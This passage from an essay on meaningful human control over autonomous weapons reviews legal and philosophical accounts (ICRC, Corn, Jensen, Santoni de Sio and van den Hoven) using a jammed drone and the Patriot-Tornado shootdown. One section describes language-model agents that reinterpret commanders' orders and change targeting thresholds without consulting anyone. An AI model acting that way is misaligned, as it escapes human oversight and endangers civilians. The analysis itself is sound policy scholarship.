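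McFarland could reply that she needn't foresee each result. A casino owner can't predict any spin of the roulette wheel, yet controls fairly well what share of the bets the casino keeps over a year. A programmer with good test results has similar control over how often the software makes mistakes, but not over the engagement at the barn. That control is also weaker than the casino owner's, because dust can change the software's error rate, while the odds at roulette stay the same all year.

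### A thermostat, a landmine and a trained network

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Control has four conditions under this definition. People must be able to set goals and change them. Their system must sense its surroundings, decide and intervene in a continuing loop. The system must also have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and the goals of its parts must fit the overall goal. The paper also treats control as relative, so one person may have it while another has lost it, and someone may lose it at one level but keep it at another. None of this is specific to weapons, so it allows a comparison between the drone and simpler devices.

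Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees and goes to bed controls the bedroom's temperature all night, even though nobody supervises the thermostat or approves each burst of heating. This example best supports McFarland's position because it shows that a person can control something through a device that nobody is watching.

The makers of a landmine determine its behaviour completely, since it explodes when something heavy enough presses on it. They can predict its response to a given vehicle better than anyone can predict a classifier's. But it is very hard to believe that they control whom it kills, because it will explode under a school bus as readily as under a tank. Determining what a device does is therefore not enough to control the outcome, even when the device is perfectly predictable.

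| Question | Thermostat | Landmine | Classifier in the jammed drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it measure what its user cares about? | Yes, temperature | No, only weight or pressure | Partly, through likeness to labelled pictures |
| Can its makers say how it will respond to a given input? | Yes | Yes | Often only by running it |
| Can anyone change its goal while it is working? | Yes, at the dial | Only by returning to it | No, because the radio link is down |
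| Can it correct its own mistakes? | Yes, an overheated room cools again | No | No, the bomb has already fallen |

Unlike the mine, the classifier separates most tanks from most buses, so people who want to destroy only tanks will get much closer to that goal with the drone. But the drone is harder to trust than the thermostat. A thermostat can be wrong for ten minutes without harm, because it measures the room again and corrects the error. The drone also senses, decides and intervenes in a loop, but it may kill someone each time.

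The thermostat example also supports the commander's claim to control more than the programmer's. The person who turned the dial controls the bedroom's temperature. The engineer who designed the thermostat doesn't, unless the factory sealed the dial at 20 degrees, in which case she has fixed the temperature of thousands of rooms. A programmer who sets a threshold that users can't change is in much the same position, because she strongly influences how all the drones behave but can't adjust any one of them.

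McFarland later wrote more about the ability to intervene in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* (2022), which is about what the law requires, whereas his blog post was about what control is. He argues that whoever bears the legal duties in an attack must have enough information about it, and enough ability to change what the weapon does as circumstances change. How much is enough depends on managing risk. Armed forces already tolerate some inability to intervene, since they can't steer every missile in flight and they leave mines unattended for long periods. But autonomous weapons bring risks of their own, including the behaviour of complex software, its tendency to fail when it faces problems its developers didn't plan for, and "runaway failure" that nobody can stop. The brigade ran all of these risks for two hours. If McFarland is right, someone should have weighed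 them before launch, even though people wrote the software.

### Software that interprets orders

When software uses a classifier, people write the rules for what happens after it returns a number, even if how it arrives at that number is obscure. With a general-purpose language model, people no longer write many of those rules. Suppose a commander types an order in plain English to keep enemy armour away from the bridge and avoid civilians. An agent built on a language model divides the order into smaller tasks, picks the sensors for each and revises the plan as reports come in. What "avoid" means in practice depends on the model's output. Nobody has specified the process for reaching the commander's goal, so the machine is no longer, in any useful sense, carrying out a process that people defined.

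Davidovic examines agents of this kind that would combine battlefield data and manage operations. An agent that has seen tree shade change a vehicle's apparent colour might accept lower confidence the next time, or send another sensor, without asking anyone. Even if a developer has written a rule about when to consult a person, the language model interprets it. Because the agent remembers earlier events, it may also respond differently to two situations that look the same to an observer. The observer can't easily tell whether the agent had better information or made a mistake.

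She considers the objection that human judgement during development and testing is sufficient. She agrees that people needn't decide at every step, but thinks their judgement can be so far removed from the outcome that it no longer serves its purposes, such as safety and being able to say who is responsible. At a minimum, she argues, human judgement must form part of an ordinary explanation of why a particular target was struck. She argues that with these agents, the developer's intent and the commander's don't sufficiently explain this, even together.

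Her test has the odd result that the designers' judgement explains the successes of the drone over the valley but not its mistakes, which are the cases where people most want to find some control. If the drone bombs a tank, human judgement explains the attack, because the army wanted to destroy tanks there and this was one. If it bombs the tractor in the muddy field, the explanation is a pattern in the training pictures that nobody judged to be a reason for an attack.

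Davidovic's examples are partly forecasts. Her main one is Lattice, a battle-management platform made by the American company Anduril, and she says there is no public evidence that it has a language model at its centre. There is clear demand for such systems, though, since in January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. She is less worried about weapons like the invented drone, and thinks human involvement can reduce the safety risks of object recognition in one-way attack systems. One of her remedies is to keep some of an agent's governing rules where the language model does not interpret them, as the programmer did with the search area.

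Another commenter had asked McFarland about chips that would let computers learn with little human input. He replied that any new capability would still have to satisfy the existing legal and ethical constraints, and that armed forces should use it only to the extent that it did. This rule about when to use a weapon also works for language models, but it gives no reason to think that anyone controls a weapon that breaks it.

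### If no machine decides, does a person?

Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, uses moral philosophy to reach a view close to McFarland's. He argues that an autonomous weapon is either a genuine agent or "a socially-constructed institution that has been physically instantiated", meaning a set of human procedures in the form of a machine. In a summary for an Oxford ethics blog, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, he adds that it makes no moral difference whether software or an office full of workers carries out the procedures. If the weapon isn't an agent, the people behind it are responsible for any harm they knew or should have known about and could have prevented. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident like any other equipment failure.

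He concedes that learning algorithms might make a weapon's decisions truly its own, but says the weapon would then be a full moral agent with responsibilities and perhaps rights, and switching it off might wrong it. He rejects any middle case between such an agent and a weapon that carries out its programmers' decisions. In a newspaper essay, *The ‘Killer Robots’ Are Us*, he doubts whether meaningful human control can be taken "out-of-the-loop" at all. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) also describes these weapons as executing targeting decisions that their programmers made, but still finds this morally problematic.

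Robillard's two options leave out a common kind of event, in which software produces an outcome that nobody controls. Schwarz recalls that in 2010, high-frequency trading programs took about 600 points off the Dow Jones index within minutes, and investigators needed years to work out why. The programs were not agents, and it would be strange to say that the people who wrote them controlled the crash.

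Robillard partly concedes this. He accepts that a weapon's output may not match the intentions of the people who contributed to it, and attributes the mismatch to the limits on what each person can know in any collective undertaking. His argument is therefore a good argument against blaming the machine, but it gives very little support to the idea that programmers control what happens. The comparison with an office is also weak. A clerk who handles strike requests may notice that one of them concerns a barn full of people, and can ask about it or refuse to pass it on. The drone will hold fire only if someone has written a rule for such cases and its sensors detect the people in the barn.

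### Layers and shares of control

One commenter asked McFarland what was "meaningful" about control that works only in a limited range of situations, and only if all goes as planned. He replied that one has to consider the combined effect of everything that controls the weapon, including an operator's live instructions, the software's instructions and any other means. The control system "can play a part", and so can the operator. This position is much more modest than the claim that autonomous control is human control, and easier to defend.

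In the doctoral thesis *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, which draws on McFarland, Hughes (2020) describes four layers of control around an autonomous weapon. Political leaders decide whether to fight and under which legal obligations. Procurement teams, especially the lawyers who review new weapons, decide what the weapon may be used for. Developers decide how it will recognise targets and civilians. Commanders and operators decide on its missions. Each group narrows what the weapon might do, and if all of them follow the law, only lawful behaviour should remain. Hughes compares this to a golf cart whose satellite navigation keeps it on the paths, so that nobody can drive it across the greens.

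He prefers layers to the standard of meaningful human control, which he thinks would indirectly ban autonomous weapons. He points out that requiring people to control each attack with full awareness of the scene would also rule out a lot of lawful artillery fire at targets beyond visual range.

Developers have a large role in this scheme because they define what the weapon treats as a target. Hughes thinks machine learning makes their influence less direct but doesn't remove it, since they choose the type of algorithm and what it can learn. He is right, but nobody denies that developers have influence. His stronger proposal is that they lock the legally critical parts of the code so that the weapon can't alter them by learning. To show how badly this layer can fail, he cites the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller's finding that only five of the fourteen criteria the United States used to identify people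 for targeted killing were lawful. A developer who copied the other nine into a target profile would have just as much influence over the weapon, but would make unlawful attacks more likely.

Each layer removes options, but none selects among those left. Hughes deals with much of this problem through the commander, who must estimate where the enemy will be, how many civilians are nearby and how much harm would be proportionate. Under those restrictions, he says, commanders couldn't use an autonomous weapon to "fish" for targets they were unaware of. The brigade did more or less that when it sent the drone to search a hundred square kilometres for any armoured vehicle. Hughes thinks existing law can regulate most uses of these weapons, but he would probably reject this mission, and better software would not change that.

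Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar, divides control among three groups in a series of articles for the journal *International Law Studies*, which she summarised for Just Security. Designers put human judgement into a weapon by choosing its learning technique, training data and interface. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, and where, for how long and against what. Operators guide, observe and stop it. Trabucco thinks that operators, whom people tend to regard as the main safeguard, in some ways have the least control, because they tire, become overloaded and trust the machine too much.

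In an earlier essay, the Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway*, Trabucco imagines a drone that asks its operator for permission to strike a vehicle that is about to enter a residential area. With three seconds left, the operator is still thinking. The drone fires without an answer and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco objects to asking only whether the operator had control, since a planner had approved the drone's use there and engineers had set the limits of its behaviour. Designers can also affect the operator's choice. An operator may respond differently to a screen that gives a 95% chance that the target is an enemy than to one that stresses the 5% chance that it isn't, though both mean the same thing.

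All this is good evidence that designers contribute to control. Trabucco asks whether a developer who creates a weapon's architecture thereby has enough control to meet a requirement of meaningful human control, but she leaves the question open. She says she isn't locating control in any one stage, nor is she suggesting that all the stages together amount to control. Her list shows where people can exercise judgement, but someone still has to check whether they did.

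In the valley, the jamming removed all three of the operator's functions, leaving only the designers' and the commander's shares of control. The designers could have programmed the drone to stop attacking if it lost its radio link. That rule would have been easy to verify and would have saved anyone sheltering in the barn. But it would also have let the enemy disarm the drone with a jammer, and armies buy autonomous weapons partly to prevent that.

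## Choosing a class of targets and judging a particular attack

The designers and the commander had settled what the drone would look for and where, but nobody had judged the attack on the vehicle by the barn. The main objection to treating design as control is that someone had to judge that attack separately, and that no decision about armoured vehicles in general could replace this judgement. The argument goes roughly like this:

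1. Whether an attack is lawful depends on its circumstances, such as what the target is doing and who is nearby.
2. People must assess those circumstances and can't leave the assessment to a machine.
3. Designers don't know the circumstances, because they finish their work long before the attack.
4. So a designer's decision about a class of targets can't replace a judgement about a particular attack.

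The ICRC's position paper argues that the legal definitions of a combatant and a military objective require value judgements and "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". The advantage of destroying the same kind of object can also change as the fighting develops. For example, destroying a tank that blocks the only road into a town gives the attacker a large advantage on the morning of an assault, but perhaps very little a week after the tank's army has left.

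The ICRC's claim that people must make the assessment rests partly on the wording of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. Several of the treaty's precautions apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which the ICRC takes to mean human beings. It accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but holds that a person must determine whether an object is a military objective and whether the machine's processing is good enough for the attack to be lawful.

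Whether designers know the circumstances of an attack depends on when the attack begins. The ICRC holds that each time an autonomous weapon selects and strikes a target, it carries out an attack that began when someone activated the weapon. On that view, the attack includes the commander's decision but not the programmer's work. The ICRC acknowledges that others disagree. One of its reasons is that people have to make the legal assessments and can only make them before activation, which will not persuade anyone who thinks a machine could make them. Its comparison with mines is stronger, because a treaty on mines applies several of the usual rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine.

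A designer might try to make up for her absence by predicting what the weapon will do. British military doctrine once described the behaviour of automatic weapons as entirely foreseeable to anyone who knew their rules. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that a weapon's behaviour also depends on its surroundings, so knowing the rules is not enough to predict it in an unpredictable setting such as a city at war.

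### From a missile at sea to a person with a rifle

The objection is weakest for an incoming missile at sea. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, discusses Phalanx, a gun that automatically shoots at missiles approaching a warship. Phalanx is no better than a landmine at telling friends from enemies or soldiers from civilians. Yet it has caused none of the outrage that landmines have, because almost nothing except a missile approaches a warship low and fast over open sea, and civilians are rarely close enough for the gun to harm them. The choice of target class is therefore only part of why Phalanx is acceptable. The empty sea matters just as much, and the ship's captain decides where to switch the gun on.

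Designers can mostly settle whether an object in open desert is a tank, but not whether its crew is surrendering or refugees are resting in its shade. Both are unlikely in most deserts, but someone who knows the particular desert has to confirm that they are unlikely there.

A bus that soldiers use for one day is a much harder case. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries military personnel for a time, then returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes it. If the soldiers ride on Tuesday, the bus may be a lawful target that day and a protected civilian object on Wednesday. Its shape and heat pattern are the same on both days, so any target profile that includes it on Tuesday will also include it on Wednesday. A commander with fresh intelligence could name this bus as a target until the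 soldiers get off, but the designers could only have put buses in general into the profile, which would lead to unlawful attacks almost anywhere.

A person holding a rifle may stop being a lawful target within seconds. According to the ICRC's position paper, a soldier who is laying down a weapon to surrender and one who is about to shoulder it may look similar to a sensor. Legal protection can also depend on intention. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to make money keeps that protection, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as the theft lasts. Governments also disagree on the meaning of a white flag, which Belgium and France treat as surrender and the United States and Canada treat as a wish to negotiate. A programmer writing a rule about white flags would have to choose one meaning without knowing who would be waving the flag.

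The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. It warns that armies using them in large numbers might break the rule against denying quarter, because the weapons could keep killing soldiers who were wounded or had surrendered.

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that the human role should vary with the mission, the place and how the weapon works. By default, a person would choose each target, perhaps from a machine's suggestions, and states could make exceptions only by international agreement. When a weapon defends a ship or a base against missiles, a person might only need to supervise it and be able to abort its attacks. In a predictable setting such as the open desert, a program might select the tank, but a person would have to confirm that no civilians were present and approve the attack. Amoroso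 and Tamburrini rule out any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human involvement after activation, which would include the jammed drone.

So on this account, choosing a target class isn't enough even for the missile at sea. That seems a little strict, because if a missile is seconds away and nothing else is in the sky, the supervisor has hardly anything to judge, and her main job is to switch the gun off if it malfunctions.

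### Military objectives by nature

The ICRC has two reasons for thinking autonomous weapons are less risky when they attack only objects that are military by nature. One is that the status of these objects, unlike that of the bus, depends very little on how someone is using them that day. If a tank is a military objective when the commander activates the weapon, it probably still will be when the weapon strikes. The other reason is that such objects are usually easier to recognise. A weapon that responds to the sound and shape of a particular type of enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship.

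The ICRC also cites a study group of the International Law Association, which warned that sweeping classifications made in advance "would negate the obligation to continually validate the nature of a proposed target". The ICRC makes a partial exception for objects that are military by nature. In August 2026 it asked states to amend the UN expert group's draft text so that it again restricted targets to such objects.

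For these objects, choosing the class comes close to settling what the object is, but it doesn't establish who is nearby. The vehicle by the barn was as much a tank as one in the desert. The ICRC doesn't treat the class as enough. It also wants limits on how long an autonomous weapon operates, over what area and on what scale. It would allow these weapons only where no civilians are present, and would require human supervision. Each of these limits reduces the number of circumstances someone has to judge.

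Designers could build some of the limits into the weapon. Suppose engineers made a ship's gun that could fire only when the ship was far from any coast, and only at objects flying much faster than an airliner and heading straight for the ship. They would have settled nearly everything that mattered about each engagement years in advance. This is probably the best case for counting design as control, and the objection barely weakens it. But the case depends on the weapon's task being narrow, and such a gun would be useless in the valley.

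### The Patriot and the Tornado

Missile defence is harder when friendly aircraft share the sky. On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry.

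The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a kind that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them, but the object was the Tornado. The Patriot's computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, and its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on the many types available around the world. These criteria were very broad, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

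The crew, not the computer, launched the missile. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they took to be self-defence, following their rules of engagement. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms. The Board found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

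The identification equipment failed too. Military aircraft carry a device that identifies them as friendly by replying to a coded signal. The battery sent an encrypted signal and got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's device had lost power without any warning in the cockpit. A reply would have prevented the mistake. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded it. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they knew little about what else was in the air. The Board called this "autonomous" operation because the battery was working on its own; the term didn't refer to the software.

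In a statement to Parliament, the defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) said that no single cause was to blame. The American investigators, however, attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed device and found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report. But MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that within weeks a Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking it for a missile. This makes it harder to put most of the blame on one aircraft's faulty equipment.

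The case supports the objection, because the people who wrote the criteria were thinking about the world's missiles, not about a Tornado returning to Kuwait. But it also casts doubt on the idea that a person at the controls is enough to provide the missing judgement. The crew did decide about this particular object, but they had a minute to do so and knew little about it beyond the class the computer had assigned it.

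Before the war, planners could have learned much of what could have saved the Tornado, such as which missiles Iraq had and which routes British aircraft would take home. Someone with that knowledge could have tightened the criteria for Iraq or moved the routes away from the batteries. So people can adapt a target class to a particular war, which is a middle option between setting one rule for the whole world and judging a single attack.

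### Moving responsibility towards procurement

Corn, an American law professor, accepts that field commanders will have little influence on what a truly autonomous weapon does, and concludes that the law should pay more attention to the people who develop and buy it. He notes that soldiers are autonomous too. No commander can be certain that a soldier will obey the law, so armies rely on training and discipline to make obedience likely. Corn compares an autonomous weapon to a replacement soldier who arrives at the front straight from basic training. The new commander has to trust whoever trained the soldier.

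With most weapons, decisions about when, where and how to use them often do more to keep an attack lawful than any earlier review of the weapon. Corn thinks that with autonomous weapons, development and procurement become the decisive stage instead. He asks armies to define precisely what a weapon is for and in what conditions they will use it. He also wants states to set national standards of legal compliance that every such weapon has to meet, and lawyers who understand the technology to review each weapon. He argues that the standard should be higher than for a soldier, partly because the commander can't correct the weapon and partly because experts can "debug" software, whereas a dangerous flaw in a soldier's judgement may stay hidden until someone dies. If nobody can show that a weapon meets the standard, he thinks the army must not use it.

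Corn also wants to extend the doctrine of command responsibility to officials who approve an autonomous weapon after an inadequate review, if the weapon then causes a foreseeable violation of the law. Under this doctrine, commanders can be criminally liable for crimes they should have known their subordinates would commit. He admits that it doesn't currently cover procurement officials, since they rarely command anyone. He argues that responsibility should fall on the officials who make the decision, not on technicians or legal advisers. His argument therefore gives little support to the idea that the programmer controls the attacks.

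Corn's main subject is a weapon that could reason about an attack at least as well as a soldier. Such a weapon would assess the barn itself, so it would matter less that the commander couldn't. The drone in the valley can't do that. With weapons like it, the commander's choices still matter a great deal, because the same software can be wrong far more often in one district than in another. Corn's confidence in debugging also suits software built on written rules better than trained classifiers, whose errors testers can count but often can't explain. He is right that procurement officials bear a lot of responsibility, but that doesn't mean the commander bears less.

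In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues for certifying these weapons instead of insisting on human control over them.

### Whether the law requires a human judge

Eric Talbot Jensen (2020) argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that a person does not have to make the assessment, because the rules on precautions prescribe an analysis but do not require a human to carry it out. If a machine could do the analysis at least as well as a person, he thinks the law should welcome it. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, as saying in 2019 that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". On this view, human control is useful only as a means of complying with the law.

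A companion article, *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)* (Jensen, 2020), surveys what governments have said. Jensen finds no consensus that a person must decide on each target, and infers that the law doesn't currently require it. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) more broadly challenges the assumption that these weapons are unacceptable because they aren't human. Heller disputes, for example, the claim that machines can never comply with the law because they lack human understanding.

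The inference from a lack of consensus is weak, because governments that disagree about autonomous weapons are still bound by the treaties they have joined. If those treaties already place the duties on people, nobody needs a new agreement to do so. Jensen's argument from the treaty text is better. He reads "those who plan or decide upon an attack" broadly enough to include commanders at every level and people involved in researching, producing, reviewing and approving the weapon. He concludes that autonomous weapons leave no gap in accountability.

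This reading would oblige the drone's programmer to do everything feasible to verify targets she will never hear about. It also goes well beyond the negotiating history Jensen cites. Switzerland and several other countries complained that the phrase might burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. Jensen quotes nothing to suggest that they had engineers in mind.

Jensen borrows an example from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof to show that the person who releases a weapon often judges very little. An F-16 pilot flies to an enemy position in bad weather and can't see it properly. The pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system. Armies make lawful attacks like this all the time, so the law can't require the pilot to assess the target alone. But in the example, a team that included a lawyer had reviewed that particular target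 before the flight, whereas nobody had reviewed the vehicle by the barn.

Jensen still says that states may not use an autonomous weapon unless it can apply the rules on distinction and proportionality, and can call off an attack when circumstances change. The drone would fail on proportionality, and a weapon that would pass may be very difficult to build. Jensen himself quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who asks how a system could learn what is proportionate when the law deliberately avoids the precise labels the system would have to learn from.

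Even if someone built such a weapon, this would not show that its designers controlled its attacks. They would have built a weapon that assesses attacks well, but the weapon would assess each one, much as a judge decides her own cases however well her law school trained her. If Jensen is right, an attack can be lawful even if no person judged it, but the designers' choice of a target class is still not a judgement about that attack.

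### Instructions from the commander

Other proposals still leave the judgement to humans but have them make it earlier. The user, who knows more than the engineer about the coming battle, gives the weapon detailed instructions before launch. Kate Devitt, in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), takes the idea from medicine, where patients can record what care they want in case they later become unable to say. Her "advance control directive" would record what people authorise an autonomous system to do in operations too fast or too slow for them to follow in real time. The Dutch government has similarly held that commanders exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack, a position Amoroso and Tamburrini call the "wider loop" approach.

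In the valley, the commander could have told the drone to attack only the six tanks scouts had seen by the river that morning, hold fire within 200 metres of any building, and stop at four o'clock. The programmer could not have written these instructions three years earlier, because she didn't know about the river or the tanks.

Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that when people have identified particular targets beforehand, they have already made the targeting decisions at the planning stage, but they still want someone to approve each attack. They find the Dutch approach unhelpful for targets that nobody knew about in advance, and especially troubling where there are civilians. The brigade's actual order covered targets that nobody had identified in advance. By telling the drone to attack any armoured vehicle in the valley, the commander, like the designers, chose only a class of targets, though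 a smaller one. A decision made by the user rather than the engineer is therefore not necessarily a judgement about a particular attack.

Commanders also give soldiers incomplete instructions. US Army doctrine encourages them to explain the purpose of an operation and let subordinates work out how to achieve it, which depends on mutual trust. Corn thinks this may make commanders reluctant to replace soldiers with autonomous weapons, even lawful ones. A soldier can fill the gaps in an order by working out what the commander would want, but the drone can't. A patient's directive also has gaps, but a doctor at the bedside can interpret it, whereas nobody could interpret the drone's orders for it once the enemy had jammed its radio.

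Detailed instructions also depend on the engineers, since the commander can tell the drone to keep away from buildings only if the programmer has included a setting for that.

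## When a designer's understanding counts: the tracking and tracing conditions

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the Delft University of Technology philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for human control, and much of the later academic work on the subject builds on their account. Roughly, a weapon must respond to the right human reasons, and someone must understand both what the weapon can do and their own responsibility for it. That person doesn't have to be a soldier or be present at the attack, so an engineer who finished her work years earlier may meet the second condition.

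### Guidance control

The account adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They hold that people can be responsible for their actions even when these have ordinary causes, such as genes and upbringing. In their view, responsibility depends on guidance control, meaning that the action comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is the person's own.

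A person's way of deciding responds to reasons if, in a good range of situations, strong reasons to act differently would lead the person to do so. Suppose a man with agoraphobia sees someone in the street whom he could rescue without serious risk. He knows he ought to help, but the phobia keeps him indoors. His way of deciding doesn't respond well enough to reasons, so he lacks guidance control.

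A way of deciding is a person's own if she has taken responsibility for it. To do that, she must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for the effects. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons quite well, but they are someone else's reasons. By contrast, a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because she knew it was random when she chose to rely on it.

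Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the means by which people decide and act, rather like the coin. They apply both of Fischer and Ravizza's requirements to the whole system, including the people, the software and the procedures around it.

### The two conditions

The tracking condition requires that a decision-making system under meaningful human control "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The number of devices or software layers between a person and the effects does not matter.

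The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. He thought a person knows something only if her belief follows the facts, so that she would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. A weapon must likewise detect children near a target if there are any, and not report children if there are none. It must also change its behaviour when a difference like this changes what the relevant people have reason to do.

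A weapon can therefore fail the tracking condition without hitting the wrong target. A classifier that gives muddy scenes a higher score fails the condition even when everything it flags happens to be a tank. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the similar example of a program that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) also uses Nozick's idea. In one of Devitt's examples, a drone normally identifies a target in several ways, including its own image recognition, a human operator and other surveillance. She thinks that if it loses communications and has only its own camera and software, it may no longer have enough justification to attack and may have to withdraw, whereas the jammed drone over the valley carried on.

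The tracing condition says that a system's actions must be traceable to a proper moral understanding on the part of someone who designs or interacts with it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven spell this out as "at least one human agent in the design history or use context" who meets two requirements:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and the possible effects of using it.
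- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of those effects and their own role.

One designer can therefore satisfy the tracing condition alone, but that person must meet both requirements at the same time. The condition is not satisfied if only the programmer knows the drone's weaknesses and only the commander expects to take the blame.

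Tracing is an old idea in the philosophy of responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we trace his responsibility back to the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases involving several people, using the example of pilots whose aircraft can swerve automatically to avoid a collision. A pilot should check beforehand that the system will let him do his duty. If he couldn't have discovered a problem, responsibility may trace back to the designers, who are also obliged not to make such checks unduly difficult. This doesn't by itself make a designer guilty of a crime, because guilt also depends on intent and causation.

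### Four versions of the drone

The attack by the barn fails the tracking condition, because the reasons for sparing anyone inside could not affect what the drone did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that no current system would be under meaningful human control if it could start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment. They accept that future weapons might be under such control if armed forces used them only for the right kind of operation. They add that people can satisfy the tracking condition by changing a system's surroundings, such as by giving self-driving cars their own lanes.

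Suppose the brigade sends the drone over a stretch of desert with no civilians. It now matters much more who understands the drone.

| Version | Tracing | Tracking, in the desert |
|---|---|---|
| The designers understand the drone but the users don't | Passes only if a designer also sees herself as answerable for its attacks | Passes while the users keep it there |
| The users understand it but the design team has disbanded | Passes, through the commander | Passes until conditions change |
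| It follows its designers' reasons against the commander's | Passes if someone on either side understands it | Depends on whether the designers' reasons are the relevant ones |
| Nobody understands the trained model | Depends on what counts as understanding | Fails if the model relies on the wrong features |

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a case very like the one in the top row. The programmers know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This creates a responsibility gap, in which someone should answer for a harm but nobody can fairly be held responsible. If one programmer saw herself as answerable, the drone would meet the tracing condition, even though no soldier understood it.

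That seems too generous, since users who don't understand the drone may send it over a village next week. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly answer this by saying that tracing is more than a way to find someone to blame, because it requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. A programmer with no say over where the drone goes can do little to prevent them. But this requirement is stronger than the two in their definition. Under that definition, the programmer only has to be "in the position to understand" that others may blame her, which is probably true even of the programmers in their own example of a gap.

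When the users understand the drone, the disbanding of the design team doesn't prevent tracing, because the commander can meet both requirements. But meeting them is demanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon. It includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether anyone could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. They doubt that commanders can currently do all this just because official procedures require it. Even if this commander can, nobody is left to retrain the classifier when the enemy starts to disguise its tanks, so the drone may stop satisfying the tracking condition within months.

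Suppose the drone's programmer has written a rule that it must hold fire when it detects people on foot near a tank, because they may be a crew trying to surrender. The commander knows from scouts that this crew is only refuelling and wants the tank destroyed, but the drone follows the rule and doesn't attack. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system can meet the tracking condition without always following its operator's reasons, as long as it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of someone else in the chain, such as a designer or a legislator. The drone probably meets the condition here, although the commander was better informed. But suppose the manufacturer had fixed a low decision threshold so that it could advertise a high detection rate, and the commander wanted a stricter one. The drone would again follow its designers, but it would fail the condition because increasing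 sales is not a moral reason to attack.

Whether a drone with an opaque model meets the tracing condition depends on what it means to understand a system's capabilities. This could mean knowing how the system typically behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner logic, and Kozlovski (2025) notes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the account is deliberately vague about which. If it means knowing the inner logic, hardly any weapon with a trained classifier will pass. If knowing typical behaviour is enough, a tester who has seen the drone perform well in the desert has the required understanding, even though she can't explain its scores. The second reading is more sensible, but it doesn't settle whether the drone meets the tracking condition. Unless the tester has tried the drone against different backgrounds, she can't tell whether it responds to the tank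 or to the sand around it. A model that nobody had tested would fail both conditions.

### Near and distant reasons

If a designer and a commander want different things, an engineer needs a way to decide which reasons the weapon should follow. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) discuss cars that can switch between a human driver and an autopilot, and they rank reasons by how closely they influence what a system does. A driver who steers right may be doing so to leave the motorway, to get home, and to sleep well before work tomorrow. The intention to steer right is a near, or "proximal", reason because it is simple and close to the car's movement. The plan to get home is more distant, or "distal", and society's laws and values are more distant still. The ranking depends on the order of the reasons rather than the absolute delay, so someone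 steering a vehicle on Mars still has a near reason to turn it, even if the vehicle responds 14 minutes later.

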